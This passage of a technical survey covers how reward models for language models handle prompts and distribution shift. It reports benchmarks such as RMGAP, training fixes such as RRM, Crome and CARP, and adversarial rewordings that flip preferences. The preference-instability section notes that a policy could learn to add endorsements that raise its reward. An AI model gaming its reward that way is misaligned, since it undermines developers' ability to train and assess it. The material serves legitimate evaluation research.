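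The team had designed these cases to be easy, and the same reward models did much worse with instructions that contradicted their usual preferences. One instruction asked for bad examples and told the judge to rate poor responses higher. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a model that followed it would mostly choose the response that people had rejected. UltraRM still chose the response that people preferred 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a generative reward model, chose the preferred response 39.3% of the time. This is an extreme test, since few people write such requests, but UltraRM's result shows how strong a general preference for good answers can be.

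#### RMGAP

RMGAP, which Zhou and Li published in May 2026, is a larger test of this kind, with 1,097 tasks from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each task has four responses that vary in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model compared them and wrote a realistic request to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request was for a precise definition to use in preparing legal documents, and another was for help explaining the subject to teenagers at a safety workshop.

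Each request also has two paraphrases, so each task has 12 prompts. Language models reviewed the responses and requests, and the team inspected 20% of the tasks by hand. For maths and code, they also checked that every response was correct, so a reward model couldn't succeed by spotting errors.

They tested 24 reward models on three measures. Pairwise accuracy compares the intended response with each of the other three. Best-of-four accuracy requires the intended response to score highest. Consistency is the share of requests for which all three phrasings produce the same ranking of the four responses.

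| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering "YES" when asked if a response is good | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each response from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
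| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Any score that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Every pair of responses appears under requests that favour one and under requests that favour the other. A model that prefers the same response both times gets one of the two comparisons right, while a model that switches correctly gets both right. To reach its pairwise accuracy of 70%, the best scalar model must have switched correctly in at least 40% of cases, and it preferred the same response under both requests in up to 60%.

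A score that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so consistency means little without accuracy. The two DPO models in the test come close to being consistent without being accurate. They ranked responses consistently for 56% to 59% of requests, but their pairwise accuracies were only 55.4% and 54.5%. An ordinary reward model from the same Tulu 3 family as one of them reached 62.7% accuracy.

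The generative models' results depend heavily on how they are asked to judge. Qwen3-235B had the highest best-of-four accuracy in the test when it ranked the responses, but its rankings changed under most paraphrases. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of producing a full ranking in one step. They also shuffled the four responses before each ranking, so some of the changes may come from the order of the responses rather than the wording of the request. When the models rate each response from 1 to 10 instead, two responses often receive the same whole number, which the test counts as a mistake. With either method, the 235-billion-parameter model did not clearly beat a scalar model with 8 billion parameters.

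The test covers only style, and language models wrote all its requests and responses. Hand inspection is weaker evidence than measuring how often people choose the intended response, so it is unclear how close to 100% a good judge could get.

### Why a score can respond to the prompt but rank responses badly

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment and RMGAP both tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. In the experiment, the model scored 99% of responses higher under their own prompt than under four random ones. In RMGAP, it picked the best of four responses to a request only 49% of the time. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from what the tests measure.

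Suppose a reward model gives an answer 6 points for being on topic, 1 point for being detailed and 0.5 points for having the length the user asked for. For a request to explain vaccines in one sentence, a short answer scores 6.5 and a long one scores 7. The model wrongly ranks the long answer higher, even though it gives points for following the length instruction. If either answer were paired with a request for a cake recipe instead, it would lose at least 6 points, and the model would look very sensitive to the prompt.

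All four responses in an RMGAP task are on topic, so relevance doesn't affect how the reward model ranks them. The ranking depends instead on general preferences and on the finer requirements of the request. Relevance also seldom determines which response in a training pair is labeled as chosen, so the large penalty for a response that doesn't match its prompt may come mostly from what the language model learned before reward training.

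The same reasoning explains why paraphrases seem harmless in one test and harmful in another. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data, rewording the prompt accounted for about 3% of the variation in this model's scores. But the four responses in an RMGAP task can have very similar scores, so even a small change may reorder them, as happened for 42% of requests.

Current reward models can therefore reliably reject an answer to the wrong question in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They are much less reliable when a user wants something they generally score low, such as a very short answer when the model usually scores detailed ones higher. Premise 3 thus holds well for relevance, but only partly for finer requirements.

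#### Whether the labels or the loss are responsible

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared training methods. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model five times with each method, always on the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, and measured how far the score fell under random prompts.

| What the model learned to predict | Average drop under random prompts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
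| The human rating of each response | 2.76 |
| Which response won, with the size of the difference in ratings (Bradley–Terry) | 2.60 |
| Which response won (Bradley–Terry) | 2.01 |
| 1 for each chosen response and 0 for each rejected one | 1.95 |

The two methods that learned only which response won had almost the same drop, although one used the pairwise loss and the other scored responses separately. Both methods that used ratings had larger drops on average. This suggests that part of the problem is reducing a judgment to "chosen" or "rejected", which discards how good each response was. However, results for the Bradley–Terry method with ratings varied enough between runs to overlap with those for the ordinary Bradley–Terry method. A larger penalty for an unrelated prompt doesn't guarantee better rankings among relevant responses.

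#### When the prompt should not affect the score

A reward model can also respond to parts of the prompt that it should ignore. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B with pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, such as the race or gender of the person mentioned. The responses were identical under both prompts, so any difference in score had to come from that detail. The model gave systematically higher scores when the person mentioned was white or male.

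The reward model also gave a response a bonus when scoring it under the prompt that had produced it. GRPO would cancel out a constant bonus for one group, but not this one, so it can reward a policy for adapting its answers to a person's race or gender, even when neither is relevant to the question.

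## Training methods that tie the score to the prompt

Several methods are meant to make the score depend more on the prompt while still training on chosen and rejected responses. They select which existing pairs to train on, add new pairs, or change the loss.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

Mao and colleagues select pairs by their prompt-free gap, which measures how strongly a reward model prefers one response to the other when the prompt is hidden. In training, they subtract the prompt-free part of the rejected response's score from that of the chosen response, so the gap is positive if the model favours the chosen response without the prompt and negative if it favours the rejected one.

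Suppose two pairs each have a total gap of 1.5. In the first, the prompt-free gap is 2, perhaps because the chosen response is longer, and the prompt-related gap is −0.5. In the second, the prompt-free gap is −0.5 and the prompt-related gap is 2. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both pairs. Mao and colleagues' method postpones the first pair and trains on the second.

Training on a pair with a low prompt-free gap helps the model, whichever part of the score gap grows. If the prompt-related part grows, the model has learned more about what the prompt requires. If the prompt-free part rises from below zero, the model has lost some of its bias against the chosen response. A pair with a high prompt-free gap is less useful. If its prompt-related gap is also high, the loss is nearly flat and the pair has little effect. If its prompt-related gap is low, training on it may strengthen the model's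 bias toward the chosen response regardless of the prompt.

The line between low and high moves during training, starting at zero. The algorithm draws pairs one at a time and adds each one below the threshold to the next batch. Once the batch is full, it updates the reward model with the ordinary loss. It then sorts the prompt-free gaps of all the pairs it drew, including the skipped ones, into a low cluster and a high cluster, and moves the threshold towards the boundary between them:

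new threshold = α · old threshold + (1 − α) · boundary.

With α at 0.9, an old threshold of 1.0 and a boundary of 2.0 give a new threshold of 1.1. The gradual change matters because the boundary from a single batch is noisy.

Skipped pairs return to the dataset because a pair that would strengthen a bias now may be useful once the model has changed. Each pair can return only a limited number of times, so training doesn't cycle endlessly through pairs with large gaps.

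#### Two tests with built-in shortcuts

Mao and colleagues first tested the method on a model with 1 billion parameters, using two altered versions of the SHP dataset. In one version, the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training quickly raised the prompt-free gap on that 80% and lowered it on the rest, which means the model was learning to favour length. Prioritised training largely prevented this and raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy on the harder chat questions rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, well below guessing.

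The other version included the team's reversed pairs, in which an added instruction about length makes the originally rejected response the right choice. These pairs should force a reward model to use the instruction, but ordinary training produced a model whose score gaps mostly did not depend on the prompt and which favoured the responses rejected in the original data. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the reversed pairs being easier to learn than the originals, because they depend only on length.

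| Training pairs and method | RewardBench average | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, ordinary training | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Original and reversed pairs, ordinary training | 46.4% | 36.5% |
| Original and reversed pairs, prioritised training | 51.6% | 46.7% |

Prioritised training undid nearly all the damage by favouring the original pairs. It did no better than ordinary training on the original pairs alone, and these scores don't show whether the model learned to follow the length instructions.

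### Adding responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, adds pairs that contain responses to other prompts. The team uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to separate quality from artefacts. One arrow runs from how well each response serves the prompt to the label, and a second may run from artefacts such as length to the label. Ordinary pairs can't always show whether the second arrow exists, so the added pairs have labels that fit only a graph without it.

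For each prompt, RRM takes its two responses and four more from two other randomly chosen prompts. These six responses form 15 possible pairs.

| Responses in the pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 | The original label |
| One written for this prompt, one for another | 8 | The response written for this prompt wins |
| Both written for other prompts | 6 | Tie |

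When the longer response wins in 80% of the original pairs, a score based only on length gives it an advantage of 1.39, as before. In the 14 added pairs, the longer response wins about half the time, counting a tie as half a win. Across all 15 pairs, it wins 52% of the time, and the best advantage falls to 0.08. The same reasoning applies to any other artefact, so developers don't need to know which shortcuts are in their data.

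Liu and colleagues tested RRM on a 9-billion-parameter model that reads both responses together and picks the better one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also used each reward model to train a policy with DPO and compared the policies on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM.

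However, a model can fit all the added pairs and still use a shortcut, such as length, to score relevant responses. Suppose it gives every irrelevant response a score of 0, a short relevant one 4 and a long relevant one 5.4. These scores agree with RRM's added labels, but they favour the longer response in every original pair. The length bonus now depends on the prompt, because only relevant responses receive it, but it would be wrong for a user who wants a short answer. Reward models are already good at rejecting answers to the wrong question, so RRM's pairs mostly train an ability they already have.

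Some of the added labels may also be wrong. A refusal written for one dangerous request often suits another, but RRM labels it as worse than any response written for that other request, even a harmful response. The ties could weaken preferences that rightly apply to every prompt, such as the preference for fluent text.

### Adding edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that also adds pairs in which both answers are relevant. Its causal graph divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as accuracy, and spurious ones, such as formatting. Only the causal attributes determine how good the answer is for the question. The team assumes that the relationship between causal attributes and quality would stay the same if the labelers or the model writing the answers changed, while the correlation between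 spurious attributes and quality could change.

A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for a question. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, changing as little else as possible. For a question about vaccines, it might add a factual error to a good answer, and the original would be the chosen response. Because the two answers are otherwise similar, the label depends less on differences in style than it does in ordinary pairs.

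Editing an answer to make it clearer may also make it shorter, and the reward model could then learn to favour short answers. Crome therefore also places the two versions under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. A general bonus for short answers would raise the loss on these ties. Crome does the same with the original pairs, to cover spurious features that the edits don't change. It then keeps only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

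Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome relies on the language model to identify the right attributes and edit them cleanly. It also may not teach the reward model to use the prompt, because a false statement about vaccines is false whatever the question. Training on pairs whose correct ranking changes with the prompt would address that problem more directly.

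### Changing the loss

#### Rewarding attention to the prompt

Dou and colleagues add loss terms that train the reward model to attend to relevant parts of the context. Their method, AttnRM, divides a long context into ten equal segments and uses a language model to identify which ones matter for judging the responses. The first term increases the average attention that the final token, where the reward model computes its score, gives to those segments. The second penalises uneven attention, because the model could otherwise raise the average by concentrating on a few tokens.

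The team trained policies with PPO, using either AttnRM or an ordinary reward model. GPT-4o then compared the policies' responses to 100 prompts per task.

| Task | AttnRM policy better | Tie | Ordinary policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful responses | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Giving helpful responses | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 62% | 9% | 29% |

The lead was largest for summaries, which nobody can judge properly without reading the post. The other two results are less certain. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty.

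In one of the team's examples, a response about preparing meals suited a user who wanted tips for switching to a plant-based diet. The researchers then edited the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact. The ordinary model's score for the response fell only from 3.06 to 2.91, while AttnRM's fell, as intended, from 2.89 to 1.57.

#### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

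Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) based CARP, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, on the idea that a good response should contain enough information to reconstruct what the user wanted. They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, used a language model's internal representations to convert each response into a list of features, and trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's representation from those features. The four responses share the prompt's intent but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the intent.

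The squared difference between the predicted and actual representations is the reconstruction error e. CARP includes it in the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k · [e(chosen) − e(rejected)]),

where k sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the reward gap is 1.5. If the chosen response has the lower error and the added term is −0.5, the size of the gradient rises from 0.18 to 0.27, so the pair has a stronger effect on training. If the term is +0.5, the gradient falls to 0.12. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the learned score equals the ordinary score minus k · e. The reward model thus learns to penalise responses that reveal little about the prompt, and developers don't need the decoder after training.

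In tests, an original response had a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But the response people chose had a lower error than the one they rejected only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage because the error adds information that the labels don't contain. The result also means the error can't be used to tell a correct answer from a wrong one on the same topic, so the reward model still has to learn accuracy from the labels.

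CARP raised the share of RewardBench pairs that a 9-billion-parameter model ranked correctly from 83.2% to 86.8%. It has trouble with refusals, because "I can't help with that" contains almost no information about the request, while a harmful response may contain much more and therefore have a lower error. The team turned off the extra term when the chosen response's error was much higher than the rejected one's, which affected about 7% of training pairs, but safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

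#### Weakening the effect of surface features

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to pairs that the current reward model seems to score by surface features. The method edits the chosen response's formatting, wordiness or tone while trying to preserve its content. If the reward gap between the two responses changes a lot, or the rejected response now scores higher, the original pair counts for less in the loss. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, the same as guessing, with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

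The team recalculated the weights throughout training, and the smaller model reached an overall accuracy of 73.1% on RM-Bench. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy was 66.4%, lower than the 69.0% from ordinary training. This supports Mao and colleagues' use of a moving threshold, since the pairs that encourage a shortcut change as the model learns.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) measure several shortcuts, such as length, tone and flattery. Their method, PRISM, penalises correlations between these features and the score. It also gives more weight to pairs in which both responses have similar surface features, because a shortcut can't explain why one was chosen. Unlike RRM and Crome, PRISM requires developers to decide in advance which shortcuts to look for.

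Neither method directly teaches a reward model to follow the prompt. DynaCF can even discount a useful pair, such as one where the user asks for a table and the chosen response provides it, because removing the table should change the score. PRISM better allows for such cases, because a model can favour length for some prompts and brevity for others without an overall correlation between length and score.

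### How the methods compare

Few experiments compare these methods with each other. The two main comparisons both include RRM.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 72% | 77% | 82% (Mao and colleagues) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 70% | 75% (Mao and colleagues) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% (CARP) |
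| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.6% (CARP) |

These figures weight RewardBench's four categories equally. When Lu and colleagues weighted every pair equally instead, RRM beat CARP on the smaller model, by 75.5% to 74.5%.

RRM's effect on safety accuracy differed between the two comparisons. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0% in Lu and colleagues' test of the 9-billion-parameter model, but rose from 67% to 75% in Mao and colleagues' test with Llama-3. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to a scalar reward model, which has no built-in way to represent ties, and this may have affected RRM's performance.

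Mao and colleagues' larger gains may partly reflect a weak starting point. Their ordinary 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72%, while Lu and colleagues' ordinary 2-billion-parameter model averaged 75.5%. Both teams sampled their training pairs from the same public dataset, but Lu and colleagues used only about a quarter as many.

Better reward models also led to better responses in Mao and colleagues' experiments. With best-of-32 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% for the ordinary reward model, 41.1% for RRM and 44.7% for their method. With DPO, RRM and their method were too close to tell apart, at 39.5% and 40.6%. CARP's gain in best-of-8 sampling was smaller, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

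A reward model may score well on RewardBench and still rely on shortcuts. Liu and colleagues' results for DynaCF include an open 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on carefully selected pairs without any of these methods. It scored 92.5% on RewardBench, against 87.5% for the DynaCF model of the same size, but only 46.6% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where DynaCF scored 54.4%. The models differ in their base model and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does suggest that careful data selection can produce a high benchmark score without removing a preference for style.

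It is also unclear whether larger reward models need these methods. Mao, Dou, Lu, Liu and their colleagues experimented with reward models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. DynaCF's overall gain on RM-Bench was 4.1 points with 4 billion parameters but only 2.0 with 8 billion, whereas CARP helped the larger of its two models more.

Few studies directly test whether a method makes the score depend on the prompt. Lu and colleagues compared long rewrites of helpful responses that stayed on topic with others that drifted slightly from the question. The ordinary model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time. CARP preferred it 64.2% of the time, a clear improvement, but still chose the off-topic version in more than a third of cases.

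Dou and colleagues also tested an ordinary reward model on examples from Pitis and colleagues in which changing the context reverses the correct preference. The model failed to change its preference in 81% of them. RRM's added pairs don't cover how to rank responses that are all relevant. These reversals, or RMGAP's requests for different styles, would test these methods on that.

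## Distribution shift: new prompts and new kinds of response

Premise 4 is that a reward model's scores stay accurate on new prompts and responses. Reward models are useful because they score responses that no person has checked, so the premise matters even when nobody trains a policy against the scores. Training a policy adds a further shift by moving it towards responses the reward model overrates. The simplest tests keep the reward model fixed and change only the prompts or responses it scores.

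### Four kinds of shift

A reward model may cope with one kind of shift and fail on another.

| Shift | Example |
|---|---|
| New prompts | A reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts scores summaries of news articles |
| New response sources | The questions stay the same, but a newer language model writes the answers |
| New wording | Someone paraphrases the answers or translates them into Spanish |
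| New domain | A reward model trained on general chat scores solutions to maths problems |

New wording is the easiest shift to test, because rewording should not change the correct ranking. If a reward model scores answer A above answer B, but scores a faithful paraphrase of B above one of A, one of the two rankings must be wrong. Testing the other shifts requires new labels. A new domain also changes several things at once, often including what makes a response good. For example, a friendly tone may matter in a chat but hardly at all in a proof.

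Reward models often face new prompts and new response sources at the same time. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models, then used four test sets that paired familiar or new prompts with responses from those 17 models or from four others. If accuracy rises only on familiar prompts with responses from familiar models, the reward model is overfitting to its training distribution.

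### Why held-out accuracy says little

Developers usually test a reward model on a random sample of pairs held out from training. These pairs have the same prompt sources, response models and labelers as the training pairs, so any shortcut that works in training also works in the test. For example, a rule that always picks the longer response might score 80% on held-out pairs, but only 45% on answers from a newer model whose longer answers are usually worse. A larger held-out set would measure the 80% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the problem.

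Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that two kinds of reward model can score almost the same on held-out pairs but very differently on pairs from another dataset. They trained scalar and implicit reward models on pairs of solutions from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths problems. On held-out pairs, the scalar models scored 97.1% and the implicit ones 97.2%. On maths pairs from RewardBench, the scalar models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

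### Why implicit reward models depend on specific words

Developers can train a scalar and an implicit reward model from the same language model, with the same pairs and the same loss. The two models differ only in how they compute the score.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found that implicit reward models generalise less well than scalar ones. They trained both kinds on three datasets, using language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Scalar models were more accurate than implicit ones in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs, but in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. Across five shifted settings, the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and by at most 7%. They did worse than scalar models both when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the source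 of the responses changed.

Razin and colleagues investigated the cause with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the chat experiments, they trained on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The table shows average accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
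| Chat | The same chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

New wording lowered scalar models' scores on chat by almost nine points. Changing the domain can lower scores far more. After training on maths, neither kind of model did meaningfully better than guessing on chat and code.

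The implicit models trained on chat did better than the scalar ones on maths and code, and the team does not settle why. These implicit models also scored higher on maths and code than on held-out chat, so the test sets must differ in difficulty. A change in accuracy between two rows therefore doesn't measure the effect of the shift alone.

#### How one training step affects other responses

To explain the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues calculated how training on one pair changes the score of a response outside the training data. They assumed that the language model's internal representations stay fixed. For a scalar reward model, the change is proportional to

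h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)],

where h is the representation of a prompt and response as a list of numbers. The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when two lists point in broadly the same direction. The new response's score therefore rises if its representation matches the chosen response's more closely than the rejected one's. Representations largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains as well.

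An implicit reward model depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, which must add up to 100%. Suppose every response is a single word, and the language model initially gives each of four words a probability of 25%. In every training pair, "Yes" is chosen and "No" is rejected. Training triples the weight of "Yes" and divides the weight of "No" by three, and the model then rescales all four weights so that they add up to 100%.

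| Word | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 56.25% | 0.81 |
| No | 25% | 6.25% | −1.39 |
| Sure | 25% | 18.75% | −0.29 |
| Nope | 25% | 18.75% | −0.29 |

An implicit reward model can give "Sure" and "Nope" the same reward if neither word appeared in training, although one means yes and the other no. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever responses are one token long and representations are fixed, so accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. A scalar reward model can rank the same pairs correctly if its representations separate the two meanings.

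With longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of the chosen response's words can lower the probability of synonyms that would fit in the same places. In a controlled experiment, the team used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and trained on four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. On paraphrases of these responses, the scalar models were right every time and the implicit ones only about 2% of the time. This experiment and the larger one updated all the parameters, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed representations.

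Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. To test this, the team used the round-trip problem, Leike and colleagues' example of a task where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The implicit models couldn't generate a single correct trip, but they still recognised correct trips 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the scalar models.

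### Rewordings that flip a preference

A reward model's average performance over ordinary paraphrases can hide how badly it handles the worst ones. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of responses if it ranks them correctly but would reverse the ranking after some change that preserves their meaning and people's preference between them.

The team searched for such changes by finding the five tokens in each response to which the score was most sensitive and asking GPT-4o to reword the text at those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times or until the preference flipped. On harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B initially ranked 61.9% correctly, and the search flipped 41.0% of those, so the model ranked only about 37% of all pairs correctly both before and after the search. For a 4-billion-parameter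 model from the same family, the search flipped 37.8% of the initially correct pairs.

These are worst-case rates, and random paraphrases would flip far fewer preferences. Pairs with small reward gaps are also the easiest to flip. Some rewordings may have changed a response's tone or meaning as well. In one example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks to relax became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding when you're stressed", which a person might reasonably like less.

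A second method added a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. This flipped 36.0% of the larger model's correct preferences. This result is weaker evidence of instability, because a false warning does make an answer worse. But an endorsement should not improve a bad answer, and a policy could easily learn to add one.

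### Prompts on which reward models disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for difficult test cases instead of difficult wordings. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to make them harder and less likely to match anything in the training data, then took 1,000 from the resulting pool. Five language models, chosen at random from 20, answered each prompt, and ten reward models scored the answers.

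For each pair of reward models, the team selected the ten pairs of answers on which the models' reward gaps differed most. If one model has a gap of 0.5 in favour of the first answer and the other a gap of 0.3 in favour of the second, the difference is 0.8. The 45 pairs of models produced 450 contested cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer was better in each case. In a check on 200 cases, it agreed with the majority vote of three language-processing researchers 94.5% of the time.

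| Reward model | Agreement with the judge on its contested cases |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The last-place model had beaten every earlier open model in its developers' tests, but here it did worse than its predecessor of the same size. The rankings were stable when Luo and colleagues repeated the process with different prompts and responses, so sampling luck doesn't explain the result.

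The method compares reward models with each other on contested cases, where at least one of them fails, and doesn't estimate how often such cases occur. Usually one model is right and the other is wrong, so the average agreement rate over all ten models has to be close to 50% (it is 49.9%), even if all ten are excellent. An agreement rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean the model is wrong about most answers overall.

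How the team rescaled scores to a common scale may also affect the ranking. They set each model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, so a single extreme score can shrink the gaps between all of that model's other scores. In many of its contested cases, the model may then score the responses almost equally while its opponent scores them far apart.

In the examples that Luo and colleagues examined, some reward models preferred short answers even when the question called for a detailed explanation, and some applied the same standard to technical and creative tasks. Neglecting the prompt is therefore one likely cause of failure under distribution shift.

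### A case from practice: Rufus-Air

Developers also run into these limits when they use another team's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter language model in eight stages. The last stage was reinforcement learning with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the reward model. The team considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts and first scored the responses already in them.

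| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Gap | Average tokens, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 |

The reward model separated chosen from rejected responses by the widest margin on HelpSteer3. But when the policy was trained on its own responses to HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model had trouble scoring responses to the dataset's broader and more complex instructions consistently. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred this from the training run and a policy can lose abilities for other reasons. But it fits the other experiments, in which good results on existing responses didn't guarantee good judgments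 of new ones.

The team used the simpler HH-RLHF prompts instead. They also excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts, because the reward model didn't reliably detect whether a response met complex requirements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts, the final policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Narrowing the training prompts was therefore sensible for this model, but as a general strategy it leaves the most complex instructions without supervision from the reward model.

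### Collecting fresh labels

Developers can respond to a shift by labelling pairs from the new distribution. Luo and colleagues tried this with 4,500 contested pairs labelled by Claude, which they used to fine-tune a reward model based on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on maths and 7.1 on questions with several correct answers. It fell by 1.6 points on safety and 5.4 on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. The paper reports an overall gain of 3.1 points, but the changes in the six categories average only 1.2. New labels can thus improve accuracy in one area and reduce it in another, so developers may need to mix in old data and repeat their earlier tests.

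Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that a reward model's poor generalisation can force developers to label new pairs each time they repeat RLHF. They proposed a training method that adapts the reward model to a policy's new responses without new preference labels, and reported steady improvement over three to four rounds.

The larger difficulty is knowing which labels to collect. Searching for disagreement between reward models helps, and takes only 450 judgments instead of the 10,000 needed to label every pair in the same pool. But it can't find mistakes that all the reward models share. New labels are also most expensive in specialised domains, where judging a response takes expertise or good tools. If every new domain needs its own labels, human effort has to grow with the range of tasks, which weakens the claim that a limited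 stock of judgments is enough.

### Regularising the reward model

Regularisation adds a penalty to training that discourages solutions likely to fail on new data. It needs no new human labels. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) takes one such approach, constraining the model's internal representations (hidden states).

Hong and colleagues traced poor generalisation to the size of these representations. During training, the overall size of the weights in a scalar model's last layer hardly changed, so the model widened its reward gaps partly by making the representations of chosen and rejected responses more different. Their sizes spread out, and some scores became extreme. The team's remedy adds a term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

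loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²,

where the average covers all chosen and rejected responses in a training step. If the scores in a batch are 6, 2, 1 and −1, the average is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Lowering every score by 2 would remove the penalty without changing any gap. The term therefore doesn't directly limit the gaps, but in the experiments it reduced the spread in the size of the representations. Hong and colleagues report better results in all four combinations of familiar and new prompts and response models. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy on the harder tasks of RM-Bench rose by more than 5%.

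Another reward model, ArmoRM, produced the labels in the four-way tests, so those tests measure how well the new models generalise to its labels rather than to people's preferences. Developers also have to choose λ, and the penalty adds no information about what makes a response good in an unfamiliar domain.

*reWordBench* (2025) used a more direct penalty, which trains the reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. This requires generating the paraphrases and scoring the extra text. The regularised model lost less accuracy when the inputs changed, even for some changes very different from paraphrasing. Safety was the exception, probably because the training data, HelpSteer2, had no explicit safety examples. Regularisation can help a model apply what it learned from the labels to more wordings, but it can't replace labels for subjects missing from the data.

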